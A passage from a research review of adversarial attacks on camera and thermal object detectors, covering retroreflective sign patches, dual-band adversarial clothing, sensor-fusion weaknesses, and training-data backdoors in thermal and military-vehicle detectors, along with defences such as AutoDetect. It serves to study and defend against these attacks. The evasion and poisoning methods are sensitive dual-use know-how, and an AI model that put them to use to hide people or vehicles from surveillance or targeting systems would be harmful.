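Other attacks use the victim's own headlights. Retroreflective sheeting sends light back towards its source, which is why road signs shine for the driver. Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, put patches of it on signs in matching colours, so that they blend in by day and shine at night. Their software chose each patch's size and position to minimise

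E[p_night − p_day]

where p is the recognition model's confidence in the correct sign and E is the average over lighting and viewing conditions. A good patch therefore ruins the reading at night and leaves it intact by day.

The attack's success rate against a stop sign rose quickly as the light faded, from 42% at 1,170 lux to 86% at 900 lux and 100% at 530 lux, about ten minutes before sunset. A patch on a speed-limit sign worked more than 90% of the time even at 4,000 lux. According to the abstract, the attack succeeded at least 93.4% of the time at 35 metres in driving tests. At 5 km/h, that minimum also held at longer distances, but at 25 km/h, the success rate against one classifier dropped to 87% at 40 to 45 metres.

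The most realistic test in this group used two production cars, a Toyota Yaris and a Nissan e-Note. Each passed a 30 km/h sign at 5 km/h, 20 times with the patch and 20 times without. The Toyota's recognition rate fell from 95% to 40%, and the Nissan's from 90% to 25%. The reported success rates of 60% and 75% include signs the cars would have missed anyway. The patch lowered recognition by 55 and 65 percentage points.

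Darkness helps some attacks and weakens others. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) tested four kinds of printed pattern on signs and found that light reflecting off the sign at night sometimes obscured the print. One kind fell below 60% success at 15 to 20 metres and another nearly failed within 10 metres, although a third worked best at night. *SLAP* (2020), which projected patterns with visible light, reports that dipped headlights made no difference but that full beams would probably spoil them.

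### When software brightens the picture first

Some systems pass a dark image through an enhancement network before the detector receives it. Brightening stretches the darkest values most, and any perturbation hidden among them grows as well. If f is the brightening step and δ a small change to a pixel x, then

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + f′(x) · δ

where f′ is the slope of the brightening curve. Take a simple square-root curve on a scale of 256 levels. A pixel that an attacker raises from level 4 to level 5 comes out at about 36 instead of 32, so a change of one level has become a change of four. The same change at level 200 shrinks to about half a level.

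Brightening increases the real contrast between a person and the background by the same factor, so it does not favour the attacker on its own. But a change of eight brightness levels is faint in a daylight picture and twice the value of a pixel at level 4. Brightening also amplifies the sensor's noise. *CERL* (2021) found that Zero-DCE, a well-known brightening network, restored the overall light level well but amplified the noise. *DI-Retinex* (2024) adds that rounding and other sensor effects can shift the brightened values as well as make them noisier.

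A neural network also gives the attacker more ways to influence the output than a fixed curve does, because its response at each pixel depends on the surrounding pixels. An attacker who has both networks can run a gradient attack through them as if they were one.

Direct tests of this idea are hard to find. *Adversarial Purification and Fine-tuning for Robust UDC Image Restoration* (2024) lists earlier attacks on image-restoration networks that remove rain, haze, blur and reflections or sharpen small images, but none on networks that brighten dark images. *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) uses "attack" to mean artificial noise that makes the training images harder to enhance, so it isn't a direct test either.

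Rain removal offers the closest comparison. *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) looks for the small change δ that alters the network's output most:

δ = arg max D(f(x), f(x + δ)), with no pixel changed by more than ε

Here f is the rain-removal network and D measures the difference between the two outputs. In *Beware of Aliases* (2024), an attack made a restoration network called Restormer leave visible raindrops in a picture it could otherwise clean. A brightening network might similarly leave a dark area unreadable or turn noise into false texture, but nobody appears to have measured how often that would hide a person from a detector.

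It isn't clear that detectors need the brightening step. In *LIME-Eval* (2024), a detector trained on the original dim images scored 49.2, while detectors trained on images from three brightening methods scored between 45.9 and 47.6. In the road study, brightening every image lowered accuracy at dusk by 16% to 31%, though it helped two of the detectors at night. *Leveraging Content and Context Cues for Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2024), however, found a benefit from its own method at every light level tested. A developer who can train on dark images may therefore be able to omit the brightening network and avoid any weakness it adds.

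### Dazzling and deceiving

A strong enough light defeats any camera, with or without machine learning. A pixel can record values only up to a maximum M. If the scene contributes S and the attacker's lamp contributes D, the reading is

min(M, S + D)

Dazzling occurs when the total exceeds M, the highest value a pixel can record, for both a person and the wall behind. Both pixels then record M, and no detector can recover the difference between them from that frame. In an adversarial attack, the evidence is still in the image, but the network misreads it because of what it learned in training.

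Dazzling is also easier to notice. Zimmer and colleagues point out that jamming a camera disables the whole vision system and requires precise aiming at a moving vehicle, while their projected pattern changes how the system reads one sign and leaves everything else working. In the survey *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022), Wei, Pu and colleagues similarly expect an attack on the imaging process to fool the model without noticeably degrading the picture.

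The road-sign attacks fall at different points between dazzling and deception. The laser spots on a stop sign fooled one classifier but left enough of the sign for others to read, so they are clearly deception. The spinning disc is closer to dazzling, because it saturates part of the image. In tests at 20 metres, it made eight of ten other models misread the stop sign in every frame, though one of the eight also made errors with the display off. The most common wrong answer was "No Vehicles", a German sign with a white disc and a red rim, which a bright disc on a red sign roughly resembles. But the display's position still mattered at close range. At 5 and 10 metres, it succeeded in at most about 5% of frames when it was over a less sensitive part of the sign.

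### What could carry over to night-vision goggles?

None of these studies used an image intensifier or a fused goggle, which combines intensified and thermal images. Wei, Pu and colleagues list colour cameras, infrared sensors and lidar as examples of the sensors their survey covers, but not intensifiers. It is unclear whether anyone has published an adversarial test on intensified imagery. Toet and colleagues made recordings through two digital intensifiers that could be used for a first test, at least one that alters the images in software.

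Some of the civilian findings should also apply to military devices because the physics is the same. Photon noise limits an intensifier as it limits any other device, because the tube can only amplify light that reaches it. A near-infrared spot would lose its main advantage if its wavelength fell within the tube's range, because a soldier wearing a goggle could see it. Retroreflective material would return the beam of a near-infrared lamp as it returns headlights, but a patch of it would have no beam to return if the vehicle drove without a lamp.

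The success rates for road signs apply to military targets only by analogy. A road sign is flat, has a standard design and usually belongs to one of a few dozen classes, while a person in a hedge has no fixed outline. A traditional intensifier also produces a single-colour picture, so the false colours disappear. An attack that relies on a purple patch against a red sign would have to work through brightness alone, and software that looks for the purple would not detect it.

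## Does adding a visible-light camera protect a thermal detector?

Adding a visible-light camera helps against attacks that change how a person or vehicle looks in only one band, but much less against an attacker who prepares for both. In one physical test, clothing designed for both bands hid its wearers from fused detectors in 74% to 79% of images. A detector that combines two images can also fail when only one of them is bad.

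### Why two bands should be harder to fool

The two cameras record different things, so a printed pattern barely shows in the thermal image, and a cold patch under a jacket doesn't show in the visible one. To stay hidden from both, an attacker needs one object that fools both cameras, and a design that works in one band may work less well in the other.

Kim, Yu and Ro measured how much protection a visible-light camera adds in *Multispectral Invisible Coating* (2023), a study funded by South Korea's defence procurement and research agencies. They attacked a pedestrian detector that takes both visible and thermal images. In simulation, they optimised a pattern for each band alone and then for both together. The table gives the detector's average precision on two sets of images.

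| Attack | Surveillance scenes | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.944 | 0.763 |
| Visible band only | 0.832 | 0.689 |
| Thermal band only | 0.809 | 0.647 |
| Both bands | 0.121 | 0.195 |

In the surveillance scenes, the single-band attacks lowered the detector's score by 11 and 14 points. The joint attack lowered it by 82, far more than the roughly 25 points expected if the two effects simply added up. The untouched image evidently preserved most detections in the single-band tests, and the joint attack left no image untouched. A detector's score against single-band attacks is therefore a poor predictor of its performance against a joint one.

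### Early, middle and late fusion

Write x_v for the visible image and x_t for the thermal one. Developers can combine them at three points:

Early: f(x_v, x_t)

Middle: h(g_v(x_v), g_t(x_t))

Late: c(f_v(x_v), f_t(x_t))

In early fusion, the software stacks the two images into one with four channels (red, green, blue and heat), and a single network processes it. The network's first layer combines the channels, so if the thermal channel is corrupted, every later layer works with a mixture of good and bad data.

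In middle fusion, separate networks g_v and g_t first extract features, such as edges and outlines, and a joint network h merges them. The joint network can learn from its training images to give one sensor more weight than the other. But if the thermal image was always reliable in training, nothing there teaches the network to give it less weight.

In late fusion, each image has its own detector, and a rule combines the two lists of boxes. A bad thermal image can't affect the visible-light detector, but it can still change the combined score. Suppose the rule multiplies the odds from the two detectors. If the visible-light detector gives a person a probability of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) and the thermal detector gives 0.8 (4 to 1), the combined odds are 36 to 1, a probability of about 0.97. If an attack lowers the thermal probability to 0.1 (1 to 9), the combined odds are 1 to 1, a probability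 of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.6, the system misses the person, although the visible-light detector alone would have reported them.

Some systems don't fuse anything. They run two independent detectors and show the operator what each one finds.

### When one bad image is enough

Shi, Li and He (2026), in *Shifting Focus by Reliability*, simulated sensor faults in street scenes and tested a middle-fusion detector, ICAFusion. With clean thermal and visible images, its mean average precision was 0.828. Strong speckled noise in the thermal image lowered it to 0.291, even though the visible image was perfect. A simulated blackout of the visible camera lowered it to 0.371. That blackout would not have affected a detector that used only the thermal camera, so in this case the second camera added a vulnerability.

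Those were random faults, but an attacker can cause something similar with a heat lamp. Bhupathiraju and colleagues applied the loss of contrast they had recorded with a lamp to thermal street images and left the matching visible images unchanged. They tested DAMSDet, a middle-fusion detector, and an early-fusion version of Faster R-CNN on these pairs. Both had scored at least 0.94 for pedestrians on the original images. With the loss of contrast, the early-fusion model's score fell by 0.80 and DAMSDet's by 0.31. For cars, the scores fell by only 0.10 and 0.18, respectively.

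The abstract reports a 45% drop for fusion models, which matches the average of the early-fusion model's losses for pedestrians and cars, although the team may have calculated it differently. The early-fusion model became almost useless for finding pedestrians, while DAMSDet still scored above 0.6, a large difference that the 45% figure doesn't show. With only two fusion models, which also differ in other ways, the test can't show that middle fusion is generally safer.

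The visible camera gave some protection against false pedestrians created by the calibration attack, but hardly any against those created by lens ghosts. The calibration attack's dark patches fooled the two fusion models in at most 56% and 70% of images, compared with 100% for the thermal-only Faster R-CNN. Lens ghosts fooled DAMSDet in up to 98% of images and the early-fusion model in up to 91%. Bhupathiraju and colleagues suggest that the ghosts are bright enough to dominate the choice of features, especially in DAMSDet, which favors thermal features on the assumption that the visible camera captures little in poor light. The fusion tests used only simulated images.

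In the Korean study, the lamp did far more damage than the thermal-only pattern, probably because the lamp changes the whole thermal image. A patch covers part of one person and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged.

### One shape for both cameras

The simplest way to attack both bands is to use a property that both cameras record, such as a patch's outline. If the patch differs from the clothing in both colour and apparent temperature, its outline appears in both images. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) optimised this shape in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*.

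Their method needs only the detectors' confidence scores. For each band, it measures progress towards hiding the person as

d = (s_clean − s_attacked) / (s_clean − threshold)

where s_clean is the score without the patch and s_attacked the score with it. When d reaches 1, the person has dropped to the detection threshold. The software then rates each candidate shape by the lower of its two d values, so a shape that works brilliantly in one band and badly in the other gets a poor rating. When the team rated shapes by the sum of the two values instead, success fell from 73% to 51%.

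In simulation, the optimised shapes hid people from both bands at once in 73.33% of 120 image pairs with YOLOv3 and 69.17% with Faster R-CNN. Simple shapes of the same size, in the same places, had an average success rate of 5.23%. In physical tests, the optimised shapes had a success rate of 73.5% for a person standing indoors and facing cameras 4 metres away. The rate was 46.5% with the cameras 30 degrees to the side, and 57% outdoors. The detection threshold was 0.7, which favours the attacker.

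However, this study used two independent detectors, one for each band. The results show that one object can fool both, but not how a fused network would respond.

*Adversarial patch attacks multispectral aerial object detectors system* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to people seen from the air. The patch has the same structure in both bands, and software chose its shape, position and angle. It was effective in 72.46% of cases in visible light and 44.22% in infrared. If both figures refer to the same images, the patch worked in both bands at once in at most 44% of them, and possibly in as few as 17%. The higher figure alone would be a misleading measure of the threat to a two-camera drone. The team left physical tests to later work.

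A print's colours also affect how it looks in infrared, because dark surfaces absorb more sunlight than pale ones. *CDUPatch* (2025) uses a network to predict a print's infrared appearance from its colours, so the attacker can optimise the colours for both cameras together. The prediction can hold only while the print warms as it did in the training data.

### Clothing tested on every kind of fusion

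Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University ran the broadest physical test, reported in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*. They designed clothing in which some areas carry colour and others change the thermal image. The Korean suit had put both in the same place by covering the print with a transparent film, which dimmed the pattern.

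Five volunteers wore the optimised clothing, a random version or ordinary clothes, or held the unified patch by Wei, Huang and colleagues. The team filmed them indoors and outdoors, from all sides, at 2 to 15 metres, and extracted 5,220 image pairs from 116 videos. The table shows how often each detector missed the person at a threshold of 0.6.

| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Unified patch | Optimised clothing |
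|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 15.6% | 33.4% | 73.5% |
| Middle fusion | 19.6% | 21.5% | 33.3% | 76.5% |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 15.3% | 27.6% | 79.2% |
| Visible light only | 9.4% | 8.8% | 21.0% | 61.2% |
| Thermal only | 11.6% | 9.7% | 22.2% | 64.4% |

The random pattern had almost no effect, so nearly all of the result comes from the arrangement. None of the three fusion designs gave much protection, and late fusion did slightly worse than the other two.

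The two independent detectors were harder to fool than the fused ones, but each rate covers only one detector. A person would escape a system that uses both only when both miss at the same time. From these figures, that could happen in 26% to 61% of images. The independent detectors were also newer YOLOv11 models, while the fused ones came from another family, so the difference may not be due to fusion.

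The unified patch and the Korean pattern both did much worse here than in their designers' tests. When Zhu, Zeng and colleagues simulated the Korean pattern, it hid people from the three fused detectors in 12% to 26% of images. Its designers, Kim, Yu and Ro, had filmed their suit at 6 to 12 metres and from all sides, but published the success rates only as graphs.

An attacker also benefits from knowing how the system combines its images. In simulation, a pattern designed for early fusion hid people from the middle-fusion detector in 99% of images, from the late-fusion one in 11%, and from the independent pair in 1%. A single pattern optimised against all four arrangements at once succeeded in at least 96% of images for each. It also hid people from four systems that were not used to design it, in 76% to 99% of images. Keeping the design secret would therefore slow down an attacker who designs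 a pattern against one system, but probably not one who designs it against several.

### When the two images don't line up

A fused detector expects an object to be in the same place in both images. Two cameras side by side see the world from slightly different positions, so this is never exactly true. If their images line up for distant objects, an object at distance Z appears displaced by about

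f · b / Z pixels

where b is the gap between the lenses and f is the focal length in pixels. With a gap of 10 centimetres and an f of 1,000, the displacement is 20 pixels at 5 metres and a tenth of a pixel at 1,000 metres.

In tests by Shi and colleagues, a shift of 4 pixels between two otherwise perfect images lowered ICAFusion's score from 0.828 to 0.614, and a shift of 16 pixels lowered it to 0.096. Some of that loss may come from predicted boxes that followed the shifted image and no longer matched the labels.

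Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, exploited this weakness. They put a camouflaged patch on a vehicle and shifted the vehicle's infrared image a short distance from its visible one. In images taken from drones, the patch alone hid 44% of vehicles from a fusion detector named COMO. Adding the shift raised this to 60%, and further tuning raised it to 64%. COMO's component for correcting misalignment did not prevent the attack.

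The shift is done entirely in software, which erases the vehicle from the infrared image, fills the hole and pastes the vehicle back nearby. No patch could do this in a real scene. The team presents the shift as a model of the misalignment that occurs when two cameras expose or read out their images at different moments while something moves. To exploit it, an attacker would have to tamper with the image stream or the cameras' timing, or rely on a system that is already badly synchronised. At long range, the distance between the lenses matters little, so vibration and timing errors are more likely causes of misalignment.

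### Fusion that copes with a bad sensor

One possible defence is to compare the information from different sensors. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) trains a network to find the "odd one out", the sensor whose information doesn't fit with the rest, and to use only information from the others.

When two cameras disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which image is correct. A third sensor could settle it. Bhupathiraju and colleagues mention lidar and radar as possible checks on a thermal camera, but point out that lidar does worse in fog and rain and that radar shows less detail. If one patch hides a person from both cameras, comparing their results won't detect the attack.

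A second approach, used by Shi and colleagues, is to estimate the type and severity of any fault in each image and adjust the fusion layers accordingly. In a test with random faults in both images, their system raised ICAFusion's score from 0.405 to 0.613. The score on clean images rose slightly, from 0.828 to 0.832. An ordinary late-fusion detector scored 0.796 on clean images and 0.454 on faulty ones.

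Most of that improvement came from training with faulty images, since a simpler version that made the same adjustment for every image already reached 0.577. The judgement of image quality also has not been tested against an attacker, and someone who knew about it could look for a disturbance that the system rates as harmless. The system does not correct misalignment either. At a shift of 16 pixels, a variant of it scored 0.107, hardly better than the original.

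*Modality-Decoupled RGB-Thermal Object Detector via Query Fusion* (2026) describes a more cautious design. The detector's visible-light and thermal branches exchange only their better candidate detections, and each branch can work alone if the other camera fails.

Adversarial training prepares a network for deliberate attacks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A2RNet*, applied it to a network that merges the two images into one picture. The training solves

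min_θ E[ max L(F(x_v + δ_v, x_t + δ_t; θ), y) ], with no pixel changed by more than ε

where F is the fusion network, θ its weights, y a reference picture and L the difference between the two pictures. The inner step looks for the changes δ_v and δ_t that spoil the merged picture most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to limit the damage. The limit ε was 4/255, half of what the TNO team allowed in its attack on military vehicle images. This prepares the network for faint changes to the digital images, but not for a patch or a hot lamp, which can change pixels by much more.

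Adversarial training partly protected detectors against patches. It reduced the unified patch's success rate from 73% to 50%, and the misalignment attack's success rate against a YOLOv8 detector from 78% to 52%. The Tsinghua clothing still succeeded at least 70% of the time against each of eight defences, including adversarial training.

### Hiding an object or inventing one

The value of a second camera also depends on what the attacker wants. Take two independent detectors that miss a real person with probabilities m_v and m_t, and assume that their errors are unrelated. If the system raises an alarm when either detector reports someone, it misses the person with probability

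m_v · m_t

If it requires both detectors to agree, the probability is

1 − (1 − m_v)(1 − m_t)

Suppose a thermal attack hides a person 90% of the time, and the visible-light detector independently misses 10% of people. A system that accepts a detection from either detector misses the person 9% of the time, while one that requires both misses the person 91% of the time. Requiring both works better against false objects. If an attack makes the thermal detector report a nonexistent person 90% of the time, the first system passes on all of those false alarms, while the second rejects them unless the visible-light detector makes the same mistake.

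An army more worried about missing someone would choose the first rule and accept more false alarms, while one more worried about firing at nothing would choose the second. A fused network learns a trade-off between these errors from its training data, and its developer may not know which error an attack will cause.

By the same calculation, the protection weakens at night. As the scene gets darker, m_v approaches 1 and the first rule's miss rate approaches m_t, the rate for the thermal camera alone. An attacker then needs to fool only the thermal camera. An image intensifier or a near-infrared camera could supply a usable second image in the dark, but the attacks on both bands described here were all tested with ordinary visible-light images.

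## What risks enter through training data?

An attacker who can alter a detector's training images can plant an error and exploit it later. In a test on thermal street images, poisoning 5% of the training images made a detector mistake 92.5% of cars carrying the attacker's mark for people, while its accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. A similar attack on pictures of military vehicles was much weaker. Even with 40% of the images poisoned, it succeeded only about half the time, and the detector became clearly less accurate on ordinary images. Armies are exposed to these attacks because labelled infrared images are scarce, so developers depend on models and data that other people made.

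### Why labelled infrared images are scarce

Thousands of colour photographs of tanks are available online, but a thermal image requires a suitable camera, access to the vehicle and someone to label the result. Secrecy rules also often prevent armies from sharing what they record. Khmaissia and Frigui, in *Improving Automatic Target Recognition in Low Data Regime using Semi-Supervised Learning*, add that there is no common standard for recording and labelling infrared data.

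A single set of images also covers only some of a vehicle's possible thermal appearances, which change with sun, rain, humidity and engine heat. Fresh paint or mud can change the vehicle's emissivity too. An army would need 38,880 images to show each of nine vehicles from 36 directions, at five distances, with the engine hot and cold, at four times of day and in three kinds of weather, even with only one terrain and one camera.

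Some governments now hold far more data than is publicly available. In August 2026, Britain gained access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform that collects images from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors, according to the British government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the platform holds about 5 million images and video frames. Neither account gives the share that is infrared.

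Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to 12 British companies may train models on Ukrainian battlefield data, but the data must stay on the platform that hosts it. In *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data to partners*, Ukraine's defence ministry describes this as training without direct access to sensitive databases. The arrangement makes leaks less likely, but it may prevent a company from checking the images for tampering.

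### Borrowed models and shared recordings

Infrared detectors usually start as networks trained on colour photographs, often from COCO, a public collection of 328,000 pictures of everyday scenes. The network learns to recognise edges and shapes from these pictures, so it then needs far fewer infrared images to train on.

Military developers are adopting public data and pretrained models because working without them is extremely slow and sometimes impossible, according to *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a TNO study of poisoning. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) compares such shared resources to a public well, which saves everyone time and money but requires trust in whoever else has access to it.

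Relying on a few public recordings can also make a detector look better than it is. Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* that many studies of the US Army's vehicle recordings have taken training and test frames from the same videos. Many of the test images are then near-copies of training images.

### Can generated images fill the gap?

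The Night Vision directorate asked small companies for software that could generate infrared video of specific places and targets, or add new targets to real footage. Its undated call for proposals, *Deep Generative Modeling of Infrared Datasets for Aided Target Recognition*, was issued through SBIR, the US government's research programme for small businesses. The directorate noted that most image generators are built for visual effect, while training a detector requires much higher fidelity.

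The call required a 25% improvement in classification and false alarm rates over a system trained on real images alone. It doesn't specify whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points. A relative improvement of 25% would raise a classification rate of 80% to 100%.

The Army's Aviation and Missile Center has worked on the same problem with the arms company Lockheed Martin since early 2020. *Generating synthetic IR imagery to train modern deep learning detection and recognition algorithms* (Perez, Vanstone and colleagues, 2023) describes synthetic images that share the general thermal conditions of real recordings without copying them frame by frame. The team trained networks on these images and tested them on real ones from the Army's public database.

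Generated images do not always add much. Khmaissia and Frigui combined a few labelled infrared images with many unlabelled ones, then added images from a generator trained on the cases that were hardest for their first model. On the most difficult part of their data, the full method achieved a relative improvement of 29.5% over ordinary training. But it was only 2.6% better than the same method without generated images, so most of the gain came from the unlabelled images.

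Mital and colleagues, from the Alan Turing Institute and the US Army Research Laboratory, had more success with synthetic images from a computer game engine. They took a small YOLOv8 network pretrained on COCO and trained it further on night-time mid-wave infrared recordings of eight vehicles. The test images showed the vehicles turned about 90 degrees from their positions in the real training images, and the synthetic images supplied the missing views.

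The team then used explanation maps to find out why the detector still confused some vehicles. To make such a map, software hides random parts of an image, a thousand times over, and measures how each part affects the network's confidence in a given label. A simplified model explains what the team was looking for. If φᵢ measures how strongly feature i appears in an image, the weight a simple classifier gives that feature when deciding between vehicles A and B is

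wᵢ ∝ E[φᵢ | A] − E[φᵢ | B]

where E is the average over training images of each vehicle. If a hot spot appears in 90% of images of A and 80% of images of B, and a certain outline appears in 70% and 10%, the outline gets six times the weight.

The maps showed that the detector relied too much on hot spots. It mistook the warm bonnet of a sport utility vehicle for the exhaust of a BTR-70 armoured carrier, and made a similar mistake with the hot engine panel of a ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft vehicle. The team made the body of the synthetic sport utility vehicle more realistic so that the detector would rely less on the bonnet. For the ZSU-23-4, they made the engine unrealistically dark so that the detector would learn to use other features. The table gives mAP for three sizes of network.

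| Training images | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.900 | not reported | not reported |
| Real and original synthetic | 0.946 | 0.956 | 0.896 |
| With more realistic body | 0.957 | 0.964 | 0.916 |
| With darker engine | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.899 |
| With both changes | 0.961 | 0.964 | 0.907 |

Simply adding synthetic images produced most of the improvement to 96.1%, and the explanation maps contributed the last 1.5 points. On the large network, the more realistic body alone worked better than both changes together. The tests used the same vehicles and recordings as the training, so they don't measure how well the detector would work in a new place or with a different camera.

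Synthetic images also require trust in outside data. The 3D vehicle models in this study came from free online sources, and the network had been trained on a public collection of photographs.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Poisoning can make a detector worse overall, but a developer will probably notice that during testing. A backdoor is harder to find because the detector works normally unless its input contains a particular mark, called a trigger.

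To plant one, an attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training images and changes their labels. A car with the trigger might get the label "person". If the attacker wants the car to vanish, they delete its label, which teaches the network to treat a car with the trigger as background. The developer then trains on the whole set as usual:

θ* = arg min_θ [ Σ_clean L(f(x; θ), y) + Σ_poisoned L(f(x + t; θ), y′) ]

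Here f is the detector, θ its weights, L the training loss, x an image, y its correct labels, t the trigger, and y′ the attacker's false labels. The detector learns the normal task from the clean images and an exception to it from the poisoned ones. Under the simplified formula for feature weights, a mark that often appears with the label "person" and never with "car" is strong evidence that an object is a person.

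After training, the attacker only needs a way to put the trigger in front of the camera, not access to the system. The trigger exploits a weakness that the attacker created in the network, so it doesn't depend on an existing one as an adversarial patch does.

"Clean-label" attacks alter only the images and leave the labels correct, which makes them harder to find by inspection.

### A backdoor in a thermal detector

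Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, describe their work as the first study of backdoors in thermal infrared detectors. They used civilian street images from FLIR and tried to make a YOLOv5 detector report cars as people. Because thermal images have no colour and little texture, the trigger was a plain area warmer or cooler than the car. The table shows how the attack's success varied with the share of poisoned images. The researchers measured success only on cars that the detector found without the trigger.

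| Images poisoned | Attack success | Change in mAP, people | Change in mAP, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52.8% | +0.1 points | −0.5 points |
| 2% | 85.3% | −1.0 points | −1.1 points |
| 5% | 92.5% | −0.8 points | −0.8 points |
| 10% | 97.3% | −4.8 points | −2.6 points |
| 20% | 97.9% | −5.6 points | −3.4 points |

At 5%, accuracy drops so slightly that a developer would have little reason to suspect anything. In a collection of 10,000 images, 5% is 500 images and 1% is 100.

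In another version, a trigger near the road affected every car within a set distance of it. The attack was hard to notice when this distance was small, but at the largest distance tested, the detector's mean average precision (mAP) for people on clean images fell by almost 32 points.

The trigger's temperature could also turn the backdoor on and off. In physical tests in a car park, the trigger succeeded 96% to 98% of the time at the right temperature and 6% to 9% at the wrong one. An inspector who saw the trigger while it was inactive would find that the detector worked normally.

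The physical results probably overstate how well the attack would work elsewhere. Yin and colleagues trained and tested the detector on images from the same few places, with fewer than 1,300 images for each version of the attack. The trigger may fail against backgrounds that were not in the training images.

They also tried three countermeasures. Two remove parts of the network that might contain the backdoor. In one example, this lowered the attack's success to 63%, but also cut the detector's accuracy for people from 78% to 26% and for cars from 82% to 43%. The third, Neural Cleanse, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model, and did not flag either version of the attack. But it was designed for classifiers, so the team had to adapt it by cutting individual objects out of the images.

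### TNO's attack on military vehicle images

Liezenga and colleagues tested data poisoning using images of military vehicles. They collected 1,456 images from public online sources, with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They mention no infrared images in their description, so the results probably apply only to ordinary photographs.

The team adapted an earlier attack called BadDet. The attack put a small patch in the corner of each poisoned image and changed the label of every object in it to "military truck". They then trained two detectors on the images, trying nine patch sizes. The table shows the most successful attack at each level of poisoning, with the detector's F1 score on clean images. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R).

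| Detector | Images poisoned | Highest attack success | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | none | – | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5% |
| YOLOv10 | none | – | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1% |

Even these rates may exaggerate the effect of the patch. In many cases, the detectors classified objects as trucks just as frequently in clean images, apparently because so many training labels were wrong. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the false labels caused most of the errors and that the detectors had hardly learned to associate the patch with trucks. They conclude that poisoning attacks on object detectors are still underdeveloped.

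The thermal study suggests a less reassuring conclusion, since its attack needed only a few per cent of the images to be poisoned. The design of the trigger may explain much of the difference. Yin and colleagues put the trigger on each car and scaled it to the car's size, while the TNO patch sat in a corner and had to change the labels of everything in the picture. The choice of images also affects the success rate. The original BadDet attack, with 30% of images poisoned, succeeded 48.5% of the time on COCO and 75.7% on another collection of everyday images.

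In their main experiments, both teams poisoned the final set of training images rather than testing a backdoor hidden in a borrowed network. It is unclear whether a backdoor planted with colour photographs would survive further training on infrared images, where a coloured trigger would lose its colour.

### Finding poisoned images before training

Liezenga and colleagues also developed AutoDetect to check datasets quickly before training. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs should rebuild ordinary scenes well but artificial patches badly.

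The software compares each image with its reconstruction and averages the error over a small square window w:

e_w = (1 / |w|) · Σ_{i in w} d(xᵢ, x̂ᵢ)

where |w| is the number of pixels in the window, x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value of pixel i, and d measures its difference from the original. The window is 25 pixels wide and moves across the image one pixel at a time. The software does this first for a set of clean images and fits a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, to all the window errors. It then flags a new image if its largest window error is unusually high:

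Φ((e_max − μ) / σ) > t

Here Φ converts the error to a percentile, and t is a threshold set by the user, which the team recommends keeping at 0.95 or higher. The software compares the worst of tens of thousands of windows in an image with the distribution of all windows, so a threshold of 0.95 does not imply a 5% false alarm rate on clean images.

To test the method, the team used every test image twice, once clean and once with a patch. They scored each detection method by the probability that it rates a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

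| Method | COCO | Military vehicles | VOC2007 (everyday photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
| PAD, a patch locator | 0.633 | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM, for industrial inspection | 0.637 | 0.538 | 0.555 |

Three other industrial inspection methods scored about 0.5 on COCO, so the team did not test them further. These methods look for small defects in near-identical products, and photographs of streets and fields vary too much for this to work. PAD did fairly well on the military images and failed mainly on the larger collections, but it was also very slow. Another method, TRACE, scored 0.924 and 0.939 on the two everyday collections in its developers' own tests, but it examines the trained model instead of the dataset.

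The test conditions favoured AutoDetect, because the patch was as wide as the window. On COCO, the score fell to 0.80 for a patch 20 pixels wide and to 0.50 for one 10 pixels wide. The team doubts that such small patches can poison a detector, but in its attack tests the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate against YOLOv10 at 30% poisoning. The false labels may have caused that result.

AutoDetect also had more trouble finding patches with less contrast. This could be a problem in infrared, where a trigger can be a plain warm or cool area that an autoencoder might rebuild easily. The published tests don't cover such triggers or patches photographed in a real scene. AutoDetect also doesn't examine labels, so it would miss an attack that changed only the labels.

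In practice, poisoned images would also be much rarer than in the test. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images are poisoned, and that the software correctly sorts 95% of both clean and poisoned images. It would flag 95 poisoned images and 495 clean ones. Someone could then check 590 images by hand instead of 10,000, but the five poisoned images it missed would remain in the training set. Liezenga and colleagues did not measure whether removing the flagged images would prevent the backdoor.

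### Is data corruption becoming a military strategy?

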